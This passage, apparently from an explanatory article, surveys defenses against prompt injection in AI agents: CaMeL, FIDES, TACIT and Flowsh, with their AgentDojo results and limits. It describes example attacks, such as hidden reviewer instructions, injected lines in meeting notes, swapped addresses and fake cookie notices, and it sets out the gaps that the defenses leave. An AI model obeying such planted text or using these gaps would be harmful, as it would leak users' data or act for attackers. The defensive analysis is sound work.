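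Zhou and colleagues count this as one of the five boundaries of a model service and divide it in two. The first part separates the developer's instructions from the user's request and determines whether users can override the developer. The second separates the user's request from outside content, which should be treated as data. If a model obeys an instruction in a stranger's email, the stranger has crossed the second boundary by prompt injection.

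### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

SQL injection relies on a similar confusion, but programmers know how to prevent it. The clinic's booking program was vulnerable because it pasted the visitor's text into its query. A safer program uses a parameterized query. It sends the database a fixed query with a placeholder for the name, and sends the visitor's text separately to fill it. If someone types SQL into the name field, the database searches for a patient with that text as their name and doesn't run it as a command.

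In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns engineers not to expect a fix for language models like the one for SQL injection. A database handles instructions and data differently, but a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. If a recruiter asks a model to score a job application in which the applicant has hidden a request for approval, both requests reach the model as text.

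Developers put markers between the parts of a model's input, but the markers are in the same stream as everything else, and Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, considers them insufficient. Rescorla mentions 18 scientific papers in which a researcher found hidden instructions to AI reviewers, such as a demand for a positive review. It isn't clear whether the instructions worked.

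David C suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its special powers for someone who lacks them. Engineers can usually repair such a program, but David C thinks models may never be fully repairable, so designers should ask what would happen if an attacker had direct access to the model's tools. If that would be intolerable, a language model may be the wrong choice. Shostack likewise calls prompt injection "currently unsolvable".

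### Marking the boundary in the text

One response is to make the boundary easier for the model to recognize. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025), a security framework by contributors from several technology companies, wraps the user's commands and tool outputs in different tags and adds instructions about how to treat each. It also surveys related methods. Spotlighting marks or encodes outside text so that it looks different from instructions. Other methods train the model to rank its sources, with the developer's instructions above outside content.

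Neelou and colleagues compare their framework to HTTPS, which secures web traffic, but the comparison overstates the protection that the tags provide. A browser can refuse a connection that fails its checks, whereas a tag works only if the model follows it. The framework can also check that nobody has altered a message on the way, but a thief's email can pass that check by arriving exactly as the thief wrote it.

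Training seems to help models resist prompt injection. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested their own defense by pairing 12 ordinary tasks with 10 injection attacks that tried to extract secrets. With only their training to protect them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked nothing in the 120 trials and MiniMax M2.5 leaked secrets in three. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and a real attacker can keep changing the wording until something works.

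Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because attackers look for the other 1%. If a filter stops each malicious email with probability 0.99, independently of the others, an attacker who sends 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of getting at least one through.

Asking the model to judge whether its own inputs are safe doesn't solve this either. Shostack imagines an expense claim that includes a story about a grandmother who found it better to approve the odd extravagant expense than to argue with her employees. The story contains no obvious command, and it might persuade the same model that has to judge it.

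### CaMeL step by step

The other response is to assume that outside text may influence any model that reads it, and to use ordinary code to limit what happens next. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). "Capability" here has an older security meaning, a permission attached to a piece of data, rather than something a model can do.

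CaMeL uses two models. The planning model receives the user's request but never the outside text. The quarantined model reads the outside text but has no tools. An ordinary program between them, called the interpreter, runs the plan and tracks where each piece of data came from.

Suppose the museum's curator tells the email assistant: "Send the framer the measurements he asked for at our last meeting. His address and the name of the file are in the meeting notes." Outsiders can edit the notes. The planning model turns the request into a short program, and the interpreter runs it:

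| Step in the program | What carries it out | Where the result came from |
|---|---|---|
| Get the latest meeting notes | File tool | The notes |
| Find the framer's address in them | Quarantined model | The notes |
| Find the name of the file in them | Quarantined model | The notes |
| Get the file with that name | File tool | The museum's files, chosen using the notes |
| Send the file to that address | Mail tool, after a policy check | |

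An attacker might add a line to the notes asking the assistant to forward the donor list as well. The planning model never reads the notes, so the program has no step for forwarding that list. The quarantined model reads them, but it can't send anything and can only supply the address and file name that the program needs.

The attacker can still replace the framer's address with another. In 2023, Willison proposed a design with a planning model and a quarantined model, and Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that this design would send the file to the attacker. To address the problem, CaMeL's interpreter labels the address as coming from the notes and checks the museum's policy on sending files before the last step. The policy might allow any address in the museum's contacts and require the curator's approval for all others.

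These policies are small Python functions. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), each one checks a single tool call and its arguments, then allows or blocks the call with a reason. Such a policy can block a payment to a stranger, but it isn't suited to rules about a sequence of events, such as a limit of one refund per customer.

Willison also points out a privacy benefit, which is that the company supplying the planning model sees only the curator's request. The quarantined model's task is easier, so the museum could perhaps run a smaller one on its own computers and keep its mail there.

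### What CaMeL costs

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, travel, banking and the chat application Slack. The benchmark hides attacks in the data the agent reads. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

Outsiders have had much less success with CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun using CaMeL's published code in which none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, the rival system the paper presents, completed 59 and let a few attacks through.

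Documentation may partly explain the difference. The planning model has to write a program that handles a tool's output before seeing any of it, so it needs to know the format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents working together, had to add full descriptions of these formats to every tool, as the original evaluation had done. The 77% is probably what the design can achieve with well-prepared tools, and the 30% may be closer to what a team would get at first.

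Planning in advance is also difficult when the user wants the assistant to act on what it reads. One AgentDojo task is to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with its policies switched off, and the planning model solved this task by writing a loop that carried out whatever instructions the file contained. Two attacks succeeded this way. The two models were still separated, but the plan gave the file's author control of the tools. With policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

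### Labels and hidden text in FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a design by Microsoft researchers that lets the model plan as it goes. FIDES labels every piece of data with its integrity ("trusted" or "untrusted") and its confidentiality (the set of people who may read it). Information-flow control means tracking such labels as data moves and having code enforce where the data may go.

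When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter label of each kind. If either piece is untrusted, the result is untrusted. The permitted readers are those who may read both pieces:

{Ana, Ben, Caro} ∩ {Ben, Caro, Dev} = {Ben, Caro}

Two policies use these labels. Under the first, an agent may take a consequential action, such as paying a bill, only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision. Under the second, it may send data only if every recipient is permitted to read it. An application can require either policy or both.

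Under the first policy, an ordinary agent can't do anything consequential once it has read one email from a stranger, because its whole conversation becomes untrusted. To avoid this, FIDES replaces untrusted text with a name, such as "email 1, body", before the planning model sees it. The model can still ask the mail tool to forward that body without reading it.

Some tasks require the agent to know something about the hidden text. If the curator asks the assistant to book any meeting requested in the morning's mail, the planning model has to learn whether there was a request. It can put the question to an isolated model that may answer only yes or no. The answer carries one bit of information, which is too little for an instruction, so a policy may let the agent act on it. (The limit is per answer. Ten answers carry ten bits, enough to choose one of 1,024 options, so a careful policy would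 also limit the number of questions.)

Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They paired each ordinary task with every attack written for the same setting, which gave hundreds of attempted attacks. An ordinary agent without checks fell for 152 of them. Asking the model at the start which tools it would need, and removing the rest, reduced this to 20. With policy checks on, no attack really succeeded against FIDES. (AgentDojo counted three, which Costa and colleagues examined and rejected.) The percentage of tasks completed, in the absence of attacks, was:

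| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

On a simple average, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without the checks and 42% with them. FIDES, which adds text hiding to the checks, completed 50%, so hiding text recovers 8 of the 42 points lost. Many of the failures are deliberate, because banking tasks often ask the agent to follow instructions in a file. With a better model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES beat the ordinary agent with checks by 16 points instead of 8, though both models are now old.

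In the test that produced the perfect security score, Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. This was a reasonable way to get a clear baseline, but a company labeling its own data won't know in advance which types of data attackers will use.

The choice of policy also greatly affects how many ordinary tasks an agent completes. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared FIDES's policy with one based on where data came from, using the same agent with AgentDojo's built-in defense switched on. Both policies kept successful attacks below 1%, but the agent completed 33.2% of ordinary tasks under FIDES's policy and 62.5% under the other. With the built-in defense alone, it completed 83.7%.

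FIDES began as a research design. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced it as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its software for building agents.

### Programs that a compiler checks

CaMeL's plans are in a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects that Python makes it hard to prove much about a program before running it. Odersky and colleagues instead have agents write their programs in Scala 3, a language with strict types, which describe what each value is and how a program can use it. In their system, TACIT, the types also record which files, network connections and other resources a piece of code can use. A compiler checks the whole program and rejects it if it breaks the rules.

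Secret data arrives in a wrapper. The agent can apply a function to the contents only if the function's type shows that it has no access to any resource. For example, the agent can count the words in a secret report, but the program won't compile if the function also tries to write to a public file. The agent can also have a separate trusted model summarize the report, and the summary comes back in a wrapper too. If the agent prints a wrapped value, the main model receives asterisks, and the text appears only on the user's screen.

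Besides the 120 injection trials, the test included 11 malicious requests in which the user asked for secrets outright or impersonated someone with authority. With the wrapper, neither model leaked anything in the 131 trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 99.2% of its ordinary tasks and MiniMax M2.5 completed 90.0%. Without the wrapper, Sonnet leaked secrets in response to two of the 11 malicious requests and MiniMax in response to eight.

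These trials are less persuasive than the compiler's rules, since Sonnet did nearly as well without those rules. The rules also apply to untested programs, as long as the compiler and the tool library are correct. The type checks Odersky and colleagues depend on are still experimental in Scala.

Agents lost little usefulness. On simulated customer service tasks, they scored 0.8 to 3.7 points higher when they wrote typed programs than when they called tools in the usual way. On a software repair test, the score of the one model tested fell from 43.3% to 41.7%. A team also has to write a typed version of each tool, although agents can help with that.

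TACIT probably costs less than FIDES partly because it guarantees less, mainly that secrets don't leak. Outside text can still influence how the agent uses its permissions, so a museum that let the agent cancel bookings would need another check to stop a stranger's email from triggering cancellations.

### Agents that use a command line

All these designs must determine what a tool call will do. This is easy for "send an email" but hard for a command line, where one short command can start other programs that read hundreds of files. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, November 2026), the newest of the designs, monitors each command as it runs, recording which files and websites it reads and updating the command's labels. The system holds changes to files in a separate layer until the policy check. It checks each request to a website before sending it, because a request can't be taken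 back.

They also store labels with the files, so later sessions still have the labels. This would have helped against the thief who gave the museum's assistant a false address for its insurer. The saved note would have kept the label from the thief's email, and two weeks later the check on outgoing mail could have blocked the list of paintings or asked the curator about it.

Users may review permission requests more carefully when they get fewer of them. Kim and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users approve about 93% of the permission requests from its coding agent, and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. They compared their system with a loosely restricted one that requests approval for every action it can't guarantee to be safe. Their system needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task on office-style work and 22.5 times fewer on a standard set of command-line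 tasks, but its completion rates were 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points lower, respectively.

They also ran 19 attacks with nobody available to approve anything. None succeeded, even when the attackers could dictate everything the model wrote after the injection. This is a much harder test than a fixed set of malicious emails, though 19 attacks is a small number and the researchers chose them.

### What the guarantees leave out

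When the code, labels and policies are right, these designs can guarantee that certain data can't reach certain places and that untrusted text can't trigger certain actions. But someone has to specify the data, places and actions, and the designs don't catch mistakes in those choices. Costa and colleagues, for example, assumed that an email's permitted readers are its sender and recipients, but somebody may have shared it more widely. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that users have to write and maintain policies, which makes Willison nervous even after two decades of work on application security.

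*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) raises the related objection that traditional information-flow policies, which set out what an agent may release, must be written for each task. The paper compares what the agent does with a plan fixed before it reads anything untrusted. An injection counts as successful if the agent makes a call that isn't in the plan or if the injection corrupts a value the plan uses. If the curator asks an assistant to arrange a meeting, the assistant can then reveal when the curator is free without anyone having to write a rule about calendars.

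The guarantees also don't cover what people can infer from an agent's behavior. Suppose the assistant books a caterer only if a confidential file shows that the museum's board has approved an exhibition. No text from the file reaches the caterer, but the booking reveals the decision. Costa and colleagues deliberately allow this. To prevent it, they would have to forbid almost any visible action after the agent reads something confidential.

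Misleading content, such as the morning summary that omits the urgent loan request, is a more serious gap because it passes every check. Designs like CaMeL can stop an agent from sending a file but not from giving a bad paper a good review, which is why Rescorla calls them a partial solution at best.

*The LLMbda Calculus* reports that the same few cases remained unsolved in tests of four systems. In one, the user asks the agent to pay a bill that the attacker has changed. No label can separate the user's wishes from the attacker's, because the user told the agent to do what the bill said. The paper suggests that such cases mark the limit of information-flow defenses in general.

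Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are particularly exposed. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted the CaMeL and FIDES designs to these agents. The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, and the FIDES version 29.6 times as many. An attacker couldn't add steps to the plan, but could still mislead the agent with a fake cookie notice. A second model that checked the screen did not reliably distinguish fake notices from real ones.

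CaMeL and FIDES treat the user as trusted. If a scammer asks for a phishing email, the planning model can write a plan for it, and nothing in the plan will carry an untrusted label because the request came from the user. TACIT accounts for hostile requests, but it protects secrets from the main model and the outside world, not from the user, so a dishonest employee can still read them on the screen.

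### A true diagram with the model left blank

Enforcement makes a deployment's diagram more reliable. Without it, the museum's team can draw a boundary between the mailbox and the application, but a persuasive email may still get the assistant to send files to a stranger. If the mail tool has a policy check, the team can point to the code that prevents this, and an engineer can review it. If the diagram has no route from the donor list to an outside address, the assistant can't create one by writing different text.

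This holds because the designs don't rely on the model behaving well. Kim and colleagues let attackers control the model's output completely, and their checks still worked. The same checks would apply to a far more capable model, so an assessor can't use a passing result to judge what the model can do.
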